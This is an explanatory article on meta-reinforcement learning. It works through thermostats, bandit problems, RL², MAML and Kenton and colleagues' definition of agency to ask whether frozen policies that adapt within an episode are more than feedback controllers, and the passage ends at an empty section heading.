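# Meta-reinforcement learning and in-context adaptation: are agents that learn within an episode more than feedback controllers?

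## Thermostats, trained policies and learning within an episode

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train one program on a large family of tasks so that it can later learn an unfamiliar task from that family while working on it. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) describe its methods as ones that "learn to reinforcement learn". The program is normally a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights. In the systems discussed here, the weights stay fixed after training, but the program's performance on a new task still improves as it works, sometimes within minutes.

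Like a meta-trained program, a household thermostat follows a fixed rule and responds to its surroundings. Few people would say that it learns, and fewer would call it an agent. Yet cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and animals, described an agent as a system whose behaviour adapts to achieve an objective, and on a loose reading a thermostat fits that description. Comparing the two is therefore useful for finding out what a meta-trained program has that simpler devices lack.

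### The thermostat as a closed loop

A simple thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target, and switches a heater on if the room is too cold or off if it is warm enough. The heater changes the temperature, which the thermostat then measures again. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the effect of each action comes back as an input. A boiler on a timer, which burns for an hour regardless of the temperature, is an open loop. Any device that measures a quantity and acts by a set rule to move it towards a target is a feedback controller.

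Many older wall thermostats contain a coil made of two metals that bends as it cools until it closes an electrical contact. Manufacturers usually leave a small gap between the switching points to keep the heater from turning on and off rapidly. The heater might come on at 69°F and go off at 71°F. At 70°F it may be on or off, depending on which switching point the room reached last, so even this simple device stores one bit of information about its past.

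Nearly everything in a thermostat is fixed. The target changes only when somebody turns the dial. The switching points don't change, and neither does the assumption built into the wiring that turning on the heater warms the room. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) use the term "control feedback" in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a policy paper from Berkeley, for loops in which the actions change all the time but the rule that produces them does not. Cruise control in a car is another of their examples.

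### Policy, reward and return

Someone who understands heaters can write the thermostat's rule by hand. Reinforcement learning (RL) is for cases where nobody can write a good rule but somebody can score the results. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, introduces the method with a thermostat that starts with no sensible rule. The state is the current room temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. At each step the thermostat receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that selects an action given the temperature.

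The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of the same reward now. An action that lowers the immediate reward can still raise the discounted total if it brings enough extra reward soon afterwards.

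Lambert's thermostat begins by turning the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many runs, turning it on when the room is cold and off when it is warm earns more reward, so training shifts the policy toward doing that. For a single temperature reading, the policy could be a short table. When the input is a camera image or a page of text, the policy is a neural network, and training means running the network, recording the rewards, adjusting the weights slightly to make actions with better consequences more likely, and repeating. This can take a huge number of repetitions. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), one of the papers that began the current line of meta-RL research, pointed out that the best RL systems of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of uninterrupted play to master an Atari game, compared with about two hours for a human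 player.

Lambert's trained policy takes only the temperature as input. Training uses the reward, but the policy can run without it afterwards.

### What "the agent" refers to

Gilbert and colleagues' glossary defines an agent as an autonomous entity that "perceives, acts, and learns". In a real project, different things can do the perceiving, acting and learning, and people call several of them "the agent". How much an RL system resembles a thermostat depends heavily on which one they mean.

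Sometimes they mean the training process, which is the network together with the procedure that scores its behaviour and updates its weights. This process has a second loop that a plain thermostat lacks. Gilbert and colleagues call this loop behavioural feedback, and their example is a smart thermostat that evaluates how steady it has kept the room and adjusts how quickly it turns on the furnace in future. A training process should therefore be compared with a thermostat plus the engineer who tests and redesigns it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper that proposes a formal definition of agency, reaches much the same view. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A thermostat alone does not qualify, because it would keep following the same rule if someone replaced the heater with a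 cooler, but a thermostat considered together with the process that created it does. Likewise, the paper classifies the RL training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

That verdict is easy to accept for a frozen policy without memory, which picks each action from the current observation alone and is therefore a feedback controller. Lambert's thermostat might learn to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. An electrician could have wired up the same rule, and no test of the two finished devices would reveal which had been trained. A network that takes a chess position as input and outputs a move is far more complicated but has the same form. Given the same position, it will choose each move with the same probability however long it has been in use.

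The hard case is a frozen policy with memory. Memory here means the part of a network's state that changes while the network runs. In a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one step at a time, it is the hidden state, a list of numbers that the network passes on to itself from each step to the next. In a Transformer, the design behind current language models, it is the context, the stretch of earlier inputs that the network can consult. For a language model the context may be ordinary text: in the simplest of the set-ups that *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes, it is a transcript of each previous attempt followed by the reward that the attempt earned. For a recurrent network one can write

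$$m_t = f_\theta(m_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m_t)$$

where $m_t$ is the memory at step $t$, $o_t$ the observation, $a_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ the previous action and its reward, and $\theta$ the weights. The second formula says that the network draws its action from probabilities that depend on the memory. Throughout, $\theta$ is constant and $m$ is not. Duan and colleagues divide the labour accordingly: the weights encode a learning algorithm, and the activations, the values that pass through the network as it runs, store how far that algorithm has got with the present task.

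Here the comparison with a thermostat gives no quick answer. Like the thermostat's rule, the two formulas never change, but the same observation can lead to different actions in the first and fifth minutes because of what happened in between. Having a memory does not settle the matter either, since a thermostat with a gap between its switching points also has one. Kenton and colleagues argue that the learnt policy is not an agent because it will not adapt once it is frozen, but whether a frozen policy with memory can adapt is the point in dispute.

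### Hidden states and hidden tasks

Training will only produce a policy that uses its memory if doing so earns more reward. In textbook RL, the current observation contains everything relevant to what happens next, so a policy that ignores the past can do as well as any other.

This changes under partial observability, when the agent cannot observe something relevant. Suppose a thermostat reads 69°F and the radiators are slow to cool. If the room is warming, the heat already in the radiators will carry it past the target, so the heater should turn off. If the room is cooling, the heater should turn on. Distinguishing the two cases requires two successive readings. The best action therefore depends on the history of observations, and a policy that discards it will get one of the cases wrong.

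What is out of sight can also be the task itself. Imagine a manufacturer who wants to ship one controller to thousands of houses, some draughty, some well insulated, with heaters of every size. Nobody tells the controller which sort of house it is in. The right moment to switch off differs from house to house, and the only evidence is how the temperature has responded to the heater so far. (Control engineers have long built adaptive controllers for problems like this one, which estimate such quantities as they run.)

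Beck and colleagues express the idea in the standard formalism, the partially observable Markov decision process. The full state consists of the task and the current situation within it, but the policy observes only the situation. The general theory of such processes implies that the best policy must depend either on the whole history or on a summary that keeps everything relevant, such as a belief state, which assigns a probability to each task the policy might be facing. It also implies that the reward must be an input, because if tasks differ in what earns reward, the policy needs past rewards as evidence of which task it faces. Lambert's thermostat did not need its reward as an input after training because its task was always the same.

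All this holds only if different tasks call for different behaviour, as Duan and colleagues state. If one way of acting were best in every house, a controller would gain nothing by finding out which house it was in.

### Trials and episodes

The literature uses "trial" and "episode" inconsistently. Here, a trial is one run of a task until it resets, and an episode is a series of trials of the same task. The network keeps its memory between trials and loses it when the episode ends. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, follows this usage and notes that it matches the sense of "trial" in research on human behaviour. Duan and colleagues reverse the terms, as do Beck and colleagues, so that several episodes make up a trial. Researchers in ordinary RL mostly don't need the distinction and call any single run an episode.

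In-context adaptation is improvement at a task through changes in memory alone, not weights. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a common hypothesis that this happens because the trained network carries out some RL algorithm internally as it processes its context. The definition concerns only behaviour, so one can observe the improvement without accepting the hypothesis.

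A small example shows how easily the definition can be met. A machine has two levers, one of which pays out on 80 per cent of pulls and the other on 20 per cent. A coin toss before each episode determines which is which. Each pull is a trial, and an episode has ten. For a frozen policy without memory, whichever lever it favours is the good one in half of all episodes, so it averages 0.5 payouts per pull, or 5 per episode. The rule "repeat the last lever if it paid, otherwise switch" does better. Its first pull is still a guess and averages 0.5 payouts. On each later pull, it has an 80 per cent chance of choosing the good lever, because it stays on the good lever after a payout and leaves the bad one after a failure, each of which happens 80 per cent of the time. Each later pull therefore averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 payouts, and the episode about 6.6.

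This rule fits on one line, never changes, and stores only the last lever and whether it paid. By the definition above it adapts in context, although all of its improvement comes between the first pull and the second. A rule with a running tally of payouts could keep improving towards 0.8. Calling the one-line rule an agent seems strained, but unlike a thermostat, it gains information about its situation and acts on it.

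### The question

Does a frozen policy that improves within an episode differ in kind from a fixed feedback controller, or does it only have more parts?

One answer is that an agent that learns within an episode differs in kind from a thermostat, because it discovers during the episode what its actions bring about and changes its behaviour to suit, which a thermostat never does, however long it runs. A second, deflationary answer is that the agent still follows one fixed feedback law, acting on a larger state. This answer builds on a point that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, that any policy under partial observability has to depend on history. A third answer is that the adaptation is real but falls short of full agency, which also requires properties such as self-awareness, planning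 and coherence. These properties are on a list by Richard Ngo that Kenton and colleagues cite as a much stronger standard than their own.

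## How training on many tasks produces a policy that learns

Beck and colleagues observe that the human effort in meta-RL goes into building the training tasks and choosing the form of the network. Training then produces the procedure that the policy uses to adapt, so nobody writes it by hand. Two groups developed much the same method in parallel in 2016. Duan and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, called theirs RL², for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, at DeepMind, called theirs deep meta-RL in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*.

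Meta-reinforcement learning differs from ordinary RL in that the task varies from episode to episode and the network keeps its memory from one trial to the next. These details matter for the comparison with a thermostat because they show how much of the policy's behaviour on a new task was already fixed during training.

### One round of training

Suppose the tasks are simulated mazes, each with a target hidden somewhere inside, and the network sees them through a camera. A round of training begins with a random draw of one maze from the task distribution. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a recent survey, describe each task in such a distribution by seven components:

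$$M_i = (S, A, R_i, P_i, \mu_i, \gamma, h)$$

$S$ is the set of possible states and $A$ the set of actions. $R_i$ gives the reward for each action in each state, $P_i$ the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and $\mu_i$ the probability of starting in each state. The discount factor is $\gamma$, and $h$ is the number of steps in a trial. Components with a subscript can differ between tasks, while the others normally stay the same. In Hoppmann and Scholz's example, a racing game, the slipperiness of the track varies between tasks. This changes the right moment to brake, but not the controls or the reward for finishing.

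The network enters the maze with an empty memory. At each step it receives the camera image, its last action, the reward that followed, and a signal that marks the end of a trial. It needs the last action because it can use an image to infer the layout only in combination with the move that led to it. The end signal lets the network distinguish a jump back to the start from an effect of its last move.

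When the trial ends, the simulator returns the network to a starting point in the same maze, and the memory carries over into the next trial. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) still describes the set-up this way. The program clears the memory and draws another maze only when the episode ends. Because of this clearing, anything useful in all mazes can accumulate only in the weights, while facts about one maze have to go into the memory.

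After a batch of episodes, an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the weights, making actions more likely if more reward than expected followed them. The adjustment also works back through the memory updates, so it changes what the network stores. Suppose that seeing the target in the first trial changed the hidden state so that a left turn became more likely in the second, and that the left turn led to the target. Training then strengthens both the tendency to turn left and the memory trace that prompted it. Over thousands of episodes, traces that help later choices grow stronger. For testing, the researchers turn off this outer training and present new mazes to the frozen network.

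### Why early information pays

The quantity that outer training tries to raise is the expected return over a whole episode. For $K$ trials of $h$ steps each, one can write it as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta, M}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{Kh-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The outer average is over tasks $M$ drawn from the distribution $p(M)$. The inner average is over everything that could happen when the policy with weights $\theta$ acts in that task. The step counter $t$ continues through the resets between trials, so rewards from the first and fifth trials count towards the same sum. An action that earns little now can therefore raise $J$ if it reveals something that improves later trials. If the objective covered only a single step, or if the program cleared the memory after every trial, that information could not raise $J$ through later trials.

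Wang and colleagues built a task in which an agent can accept a smaller immediate reward to gain information. The task is a bandit, a machine with several levers, or arms, whose payouts the player doesn't know. It has eleven arms, and an episode lasts five pulls. One of the first ten arms, the target, pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays a tenth of the target's number, so a payout of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the target. The target changes at random between episodes.

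The eleventh arm is a poor choice for a player who cares only about the next pull, because on average it pays 0.55 and each of the others pays (9 × 1 + 5) / 10 = 1.4. Over five pulls, however, it is the better first choice. Pulling it once to learn the target's number and then pulling the target four times earns 20.55 on average, while trying the ordinary arms one after another until the target turns up earns 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and the target from then on.

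The network gave up immediate reward to gain information, which a thermostat never does. But the eleventh arm was the informative one in every training episode, so the weights already encoded which arm to pull for information and how to interpret its reward. Within an episode, the network only had to learn which arm was the target.

Beck and colleagues describe a version of the objective that leaves out rewards from the first few trials, for applications where only final performance matters. Training then produces bolder exploration, because mistakes in those trials don't lower the objective.

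### A two-armed bandit worked through

In a simple example of learning within an episode, one of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A coin toss before each episode decides which is which. A policy without memory does no better here than with the two levers earlier. It averages (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.50 per pull, whichever arm it favours.

A policy with memory also earns 0.50 on its first pull. The result, however, is evidence. A payout suggests that the arm is the good one, and a failure suggests that the other arm is. In both cases the evidence points to the good arm with probability 0.9. If the left arm paid, for instance, Bayes' rule gives the probability that left is good as

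$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

A policy that follows the evidence therefore chooses the good arm on its second pull with probability 0.9, and its expected reward on that pull is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Before the third pull, the policy has two pieces of evidence. Both point to the good arm with probability 0.81. They contradict each other with probability 0.18, in which case the policy can only guess and is right half the time. The chance of choosing the good arm is therefore still 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, and the expected payout is still 0.82. The second piece of evidence brings no immediate gain because it either confirms the first or cancels it.

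With three pieces there can be no tie. The majority points to the good arm with probability

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

and the fourth pull earns 0.972 × 0.9 + 0.028 × 0.1, or about 0.88. Later pulls approach 0.90, the most that anyone could expect even if they knew the good arm. Over 100 pulls the policy with memory earns about 89.4 on average, and the policy without it earns 50.

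The rule from the earlier lever example, which remembers only the last pull, would stay at 0.82 for the rest of the episode. The tally that does better is a single number, the evidence for one arm minus the evidence for the other. Pulling either arm is equally informative, so the agent never needs to pull the worse-looking arm to learn more, and the best possible strategy is always to choose the arm that looks better.

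### What RL² could do in 2016

Duan and colleagues tested their method on bandits without this symmetry. They used 5, 10 or 50 arms, drew each arm's payout probability independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and ran episodes of 10, 100 or 500 pulls. They compared their network with algorithms designed for bandit problems. The Gittins index, for example, gives each arm a score that combines its estimated payout with the value of learning more about it. UCB1 adds a bonus to the estimate for arms it has rarely tried. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout probability for each arm, given the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Duan and colleagues gave the Gittins index and Thompson sampling the true distribution of payout probabilities, and tuned every method that had adjustable settings.

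They then tested small random decision problems with ten states and five actions. The actions' effects and average rewards varied from problem to problem. A trial lasted ten steps, and an episode had between 10 and 100 trials. The algorithms used for comparison included BEB, which adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, and OPSRL, an optimistic variant of Thompson sampling. The table gives average total rewards for some of the settings.

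| Task | Random choice | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 (UCB1) | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 (Gittins) | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 (Gittins) | 438.9 |
| Decision problem, 10 trials | 100.1 | 150.2 (BEB) | 156.2 |
| Decision problem, 50 trials | 499.7 | 930.7 (OPSRL) | 936.1 |
| Decision problem, 100 trials | 999.4 | 1973.9 (OPSRL) | 1913.7 |

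The network did best in short episodes. In ten trials of a decision problem, it has 100 steps to learn about 50 combinations of state and action, an average of two visits to each. That is too few to learn the problem reliably, and Duan and colleagues suggest that their network did well because it stopped exploring earlier than its competitors. They add that many of the hand-designed bandit methods aim for good performance in the very long run, which leaves some room to beat them in short runs.

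In long episodes the network fell behind. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate recorded choices of the Gittins method on 50-armed bandits. The imitator performed as well as Gittins, so the network could hold a better learning procedure than the one reinforcement learning had found. The discount factor of 0.99 may have contributed to the shortfall, since it makes a reward 500 pulls away count for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one. Later work has made more use of imitation. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes decision-pretrained transformers, which are trained with supervised learning instead of RL in the outer loop but still learn from rewards within their context.

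The last test was a visual maze like the one described above. Duan and colleagues trained on 1,000 small mazes, with two trials per episode, and tested on 1,000 others. Reaching the target earned 1 point, and each step subtracted 0.04. Successful runs averaged 52.4 steps in the first trial and 39.1 in the second, so the network was evidently using what it had learned in the first. In 91.7 per cent of mazes, the second run took no more steps than the first. In larger mazes than any in training, the average fell from 180.1 steps in the first trial to 151.8 in the second, and the share of mazes where the second run took no more steps was 71.4 per cent.

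When the researchers extended the episode to five trials, improvement stopped after the second. In the small mazes, the average rose slightly to 42.6 steps in the third trial and then stayed near 44. Training had never rewarded anything beyond a second trial, and the network kept most of its earlier gain. Occasionally it failed to retain the target's location and searched again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly with the random starting weights.

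### Learning the structure of a family of tasks

Whereas Duan and colleagues mostly used tasks with little in common, Wang and colleagues chose families with a pattern that a learner could exploit. They began with an unstructured one for comparison, a two-armed bandit with independent payout probabilities. They trained a network for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each, two million pulls in all, and then froze it for 300 new episodes. Their measure was regret, the expected payout lost by not always pulling the better arm. The network lost less than Thompson sampling and UCB, and more than the Gittins index. (The published curves average the best 5 of 100 training settings, so they show what the method can achieve rather than what a typical run delivers.)

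Wang and colleagues next used bandits whose two payout probabilities always add up to 1. The worked example above, with 0.9 and 0.1, is their easy version. The medium version uses 0.75 and 0.25, and the hard one 0.6 and 0.4. In these bandits, a failure on one arm is evidence that the other is better, but the standard algorithms don't use this connection. Networks trained on linked arms did better on these bandits than a network trained on independent arms. They did worse than that network when tested on independent arms, because they had come to rely on a connection that was no longer there.

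Networks trained on the easy and medium versions also did well on the hard one. This generalisation is less impressive than it might look, because the best strategy for all of these bandits is the same majority rule, whatever the exact probabilities. More surprisingly, networks trained on the hard version did poorly on the others. Wang and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of the hard version was the cause. Its better arm gives a reward only 1.5 times as often as the worse one, so outer training gets a much weaker signal that the tally is worth keeping.

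Two controls confirm that the adaptation depends on the reward input and the memory. Without the reward input, performance fell to chance on every bandit. In a maze experiment by Mirowski and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues reinterpret as meta-RL, a recurrent network took about 100 steps to first find the goal in an episode and about 30 on later visits. A network that received only the current image did not get faster on later visits.

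Wang and colleagues also adapted an experiment from animal psychology. In 1949, Harry Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food. He kept the same pair for several trials, shuffling their left and right positions, and then replaced both objects. Experienced monkeys guessed on the first trial with a new pair and chose correctly from the second trial on. In Wang and colleagues' version, the network had to direct its gaze to one of two photographs on a simulated screen. It earned 1 point for the right photograph and lost 1 point for the wrong one. Each episode had up to ten trials with the same pair.

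The researchers tested the networks on 1,000 photographs that had never appeared in training. From the second trial on, the successful networks always chose the rewarded photograph, whichever one they had picked first. Among networks trained from 100 random starting points with the best settings, 43 per cent reached top performance with a two-layer memory, compared with 26 per cent of runs with a single layer.

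After training, the weights must contain the rule that one picture is always right, that its position is irrelevant, and that a single outcome is enough to identify it. The network then learns during the episode which picture is right. If the rule had been different, the network would have had no more reason than a novice monkey to choose so confidently.

### The two-step task

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested what kind of procedure the network had learned. RL algorithms fall into two broad classes. A model-free method keeps a score for each action in each situation and adjusts it according to the rewards that follow. A model-based method learns which actions lead where and uses that knowledge to choose what to do. Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish between model-free and model-based learning in people and animals.

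Each trial begins with a choice between two actions, left and right. Left leads to a red state with probability 0.75 and otherwise to a blue one. Right does the reverse. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Which state has the higher reward probability changes at random between episodes, but the probability that each action leads to each state never changes. If red has the higher reward probability, the chance of a reward on each trial is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 for left and only 0.30 for right.

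Trials with an unlikely transition distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose the player chooses right, unexpectedly ends up in red, and receives a reward. A simple model-free learner raises the score of going right and tends to repeat it. A model-based learner infers that red is probably the more rewarding state and switches to left, which leads there more often. If red gives no reward, the model-free learner switches and the model-based one stays. After a likely transition, both stay if rewarded and switch if not. Researchers therefore measure how often a player repeats its first choice in each of these four cases.

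The network's choices followed the model-based pattern, even though the algorithm that trained it, advantage actor-critic, is model-free. Wang and colleagues took this to illustrate their main claim, that the procedure in the network's memory can differ sharply from the one that set its weights.

But they note that the same pattern can come from a model-free system with a suitable description of its situation, and they suspect that their network works this way. For example, the rule "go left if red gave a reward or blue didn't, otherwise go right" reproduces all four cases without looking ahead. Since left mostly led to red in every training episode, outer training could write that rule into the weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the network plans.

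The procedure the network learnt differs from the algorithm that trained it. The weights were frozen during the tests, so the training algorithm cannot have produced the improvement within an episode. The learnt procedure also behaves differently. In the eleven-armed bandit, the network gave up immediate reward to gain information. In another experiment, payout probabilities drifted slowly in some episodes and changed quickly in others, and the network could distinguish them only by its own history of rewards. Wang and colleagues fitted a standard learning rule to its choices and found that it gave more weight to recent results when the payouts were changing quickly. The network also lost less than the same rule with the best fixed learning rate. Whether such a learning procedure makes the policy an agent is a separate question.

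### A proposal about the brain

Most of the same researchers have suggested that brains learn in this way too. On the standard account, dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, and gradually strengthens the connections behind successful actions. The prefrontal cortex also tracks recent choices and rewards in its moment-to-moment activity, as if it were a second, faster learning system. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that the slow system trains the fast one, with dopamine driving the outer training and prefrontal activity acting as the inner learner. They supported the idea by simulating six sets of neuroscience findings with a recurrent network. In one simulation, the frozen network, like human volunteers, learnt faster in volatile periods than in stable ones,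 at rates orders of magnitude above the 0.00005 used in training. Such simulations show that the arrangement could account for the findings, but not that brains use it. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, recorded from the prefrontal cortex of four rats while they learnt that a feeding site runs low with use and recovers in their absence. Early on, reward and its absence pushed the neural activity in opposite directions. Once the rats had learnt the rule, the activity moved towards leaving the site even after a reward. This fits the idea that experience reshapes the way prefrontal activity learns, though the recordings provide little evidence about dopamine's role in the reshaping.

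### Adapting by changing the weights

The main alternative to memory-based meta-RL is gradient-based meta-learning, which continues to change the weights on the new task. Its best-known form, MAML, comes from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). MAML looks for starting weights $\theta$ from which a few steps of ordinary training lead to good performance on any task in the family. For task $i$, a single step is

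$$\theta_i' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J_i(\theta)$$

where $J_i$ is the return on that task, estimated from trials with the starting weights, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The gradient $\nabla_\theta J_i$ is the direction in which a small change of weights raises the return fastest. Outer training then adjusts $\theta$ to make the return after the step, $J_i(\theta_i')$, as high as possible on average over tasks. In the original experiments with simulated running robots, the policy had no memory and received up to four such updates on a new task, with 40 samples for each.

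MAML's improvement is not in-context adaptation by the definition used here. Its policy is a plain feedback controller between updates, and only the policy together with the procedure that retrains it adapts. MAML also adapts more slowly than RL². Beck and colleagues point out that MAML has to collect complete trials before it can update its policy, whereas an RL² policy can respond to the last step.

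In theory, MAML should do better than RL² on unfamiliar tasks. MAML updates by ordinary gradient steps, which under suitable conditions can learn any task from any starting point, while RL² has only the learning procedure it acquired from its training tasks. The evidence that Hoppmann and Scholz collect is mixed. On a simulated runner that had to match speeds outside the training range, RL² scored around −150 and MAML no better than −400, where scores closer to zero are better. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, MAML reached a success rate of almost 100 per cent, while RL² improved a little at the start and then hardly at all. Hoppmann and Scholz suspect that RL² did well on the runner because it adapts quickly and needs little data, but they conclude that the published results cannot settle which method handles unfamiliar tasks better.

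## The case that in-context adaptation is a change of kind

Showing that learning within an episode makes a policy a different kind of thing requires a criterion that such policies meet and thermostats do not. The best candidate is Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would choose another price if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water as well as any plug, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Both the firm and the rock may produce the best possible result in ordinary conditions, so the difference appears only when conditions change.

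### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues explain the criterion with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can step left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability $p = 0.75$ it ends up in the square it chose, and otherwise it slips into the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

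$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

If it steps left, the chance is 0.30, so the best rule is to go right. If an experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, the two chances swap and the best rule is to go left. Changing $p$ to 0.25 while $q$ stays at 0.9 would have the same effect. Changing both would make going right the better choice again.

In the formal version, each ordinary variable is paired with a mechanism variable, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism behind the mouse's position is $p$, the mechanism behind its reward is $q$, and the mechanism behind its choice is its decision rule. The test is to change one of the other mechanisms and see whether the decision rule changes in response.

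The mouse needs some way to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine putting it in the same grid repeatedly, with the new value of $q$ throughout, and observing which rule it follows once its behaviour has settled. If the experimenter then moves the cheese for a single run, the mouse can't know about the move, so the result doesn't count.

Further changes to the setup distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If the cheese appeared at random regardless of where the mouse went, the slipperiness of the ice would not matter to the mouse, and its rule would stop responding to $p$. The mouse's position therefore matters only as a means to the cheese. If the ice carried the mouse to a random square whatever it chose, its rule would stop responding to $q$ as well. An algorithm in the paper uses such responses to identify the step as a decision and the cheese as the goal,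 without being given either label.

### Reversing the heater

The thermostat fails this test. If its heater is replaced with a cooler, it turns the cooler on when the room is too cold and leaves it on as the temperature keeps falling. Its designers would have reversed the switch if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only when its designers are included. For the same reason, they count the RL training process as an agent but not, in general, the frozen policy it produces.

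Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) draw the line differently in *Agents and Devices*. They compare describing a system as a device, by listing which inputs lead to which outputs, with describing it as an agent, by naming its goal. Starting from even odds, they use the system's observed behaviour to calculate the probability that it is an agent. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, since "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. That network can choose a move from the board position without any search. If it is an agent, learning within an episode can't be what separates agents from devices.

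Kenton and colleagues object that this approach considers only what a system actually does, so it may count a lucky rock as an agent. It is also of little use in very simple cases, because no goal is shorter than the description of a single yes-or-no choice. One can raise the same objection against AlphaGo's network. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would keep choosing moves that surround territory.

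### A frozen policy that seems to pass

Meta-trained policies look like an exception to the verdict on frozen policies. Take the manufacturer who ships one controller to thousands of houses, and suppose that in half of the simulated training houses the switch warms the room and in the other half it cools it. No rule based on the current temperature alone works in both kinds of house. Outer training therefore favours a policy that tries the switch, watches the temperature, and acts on the result. Before an episode begins, an electrician can reverse the wiring, and the frozen controller will behave differently because its switch now has a different effect. (Some adaptive controllers designed by engineers can pass this test as well.)

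The frozen policy may therefore be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' criterion, even without its training process, for the kinds of change it met in training. This inference from their definition goes against their general conclusion about frozen policies, but an example in their appendix supports it. Their method classifies a bandit algorithm as an agent because its policy at the second pull depends on the arm and the reward at the first. A standard bandit algorithm's code is as fixed as a frozen network's weights. If stored results are enough to make that fixed program an agent, they should also be enough for a frozen network that solves the same bandit problems.

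The two-step task shows how limited this agency can be. It has the same structure and probabilities as the mouse's problem, with $p = 0.75$ for the transitions and $q = 0.9$ for the rewards. The better state can change from one episode to the next, which is equivalent to switching $q$ between 0.9 and 0.1, and Wang and colleagues' frozen network changed its choices accordingly.

The transition probabilities, the counterpart of $p$, never varied in training. Suppose the network follows the kind of rule that Wang and colleagues suspect, and goes left whenever the last trial suggested that red was the better state. From the second trial on, this rule earns an average of 0.66 per trial. If somebody swapped the transitions so that left mostly led to blue, the same rule would earn 0.34, which is worse than guessing, and more trials would not correct it. Such a network would adapt to a change in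 the rewards, as the mouse does, but would fail like the thermostat when the transitions changed.

The formal procedure, applied strictly, is an even harder test. The mouse stops responding to the cheese's location once its steps no longer affect where it ends up. But a network with the simple rule would keep going left after a reward in red, even if its choices had stopped affecting which state came next. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure works for agents that always choose optimally and never switch rules without a reason, and a trained network can at best come close to that.

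The inference also depends on what counts as a mechanism. The rewards and transition probabilities that differ between tasks must count, and they must stay constant throughout the episode so that its trials correspond to the mouse's repeated runs. If they changed only in the last trial, the policy would have no chance to adapt.

The definition of the policy's decision rule is more contentious. The rule could be how the policy responds to an observation given its current memory, in which case it changes during an episode. Or it could be the whole function from histories to actions, which the weights fix before the episode begins and which rewiring the heater cannot alter. In the bandit example, Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow from the first reward to the policy at the second pull, so they let the rule change. Someone else could represent the same behaviour by drawing the arrow to the second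 pull itself, treating the reward as information that an unchanging policy uses.

### Degrees of functional agency

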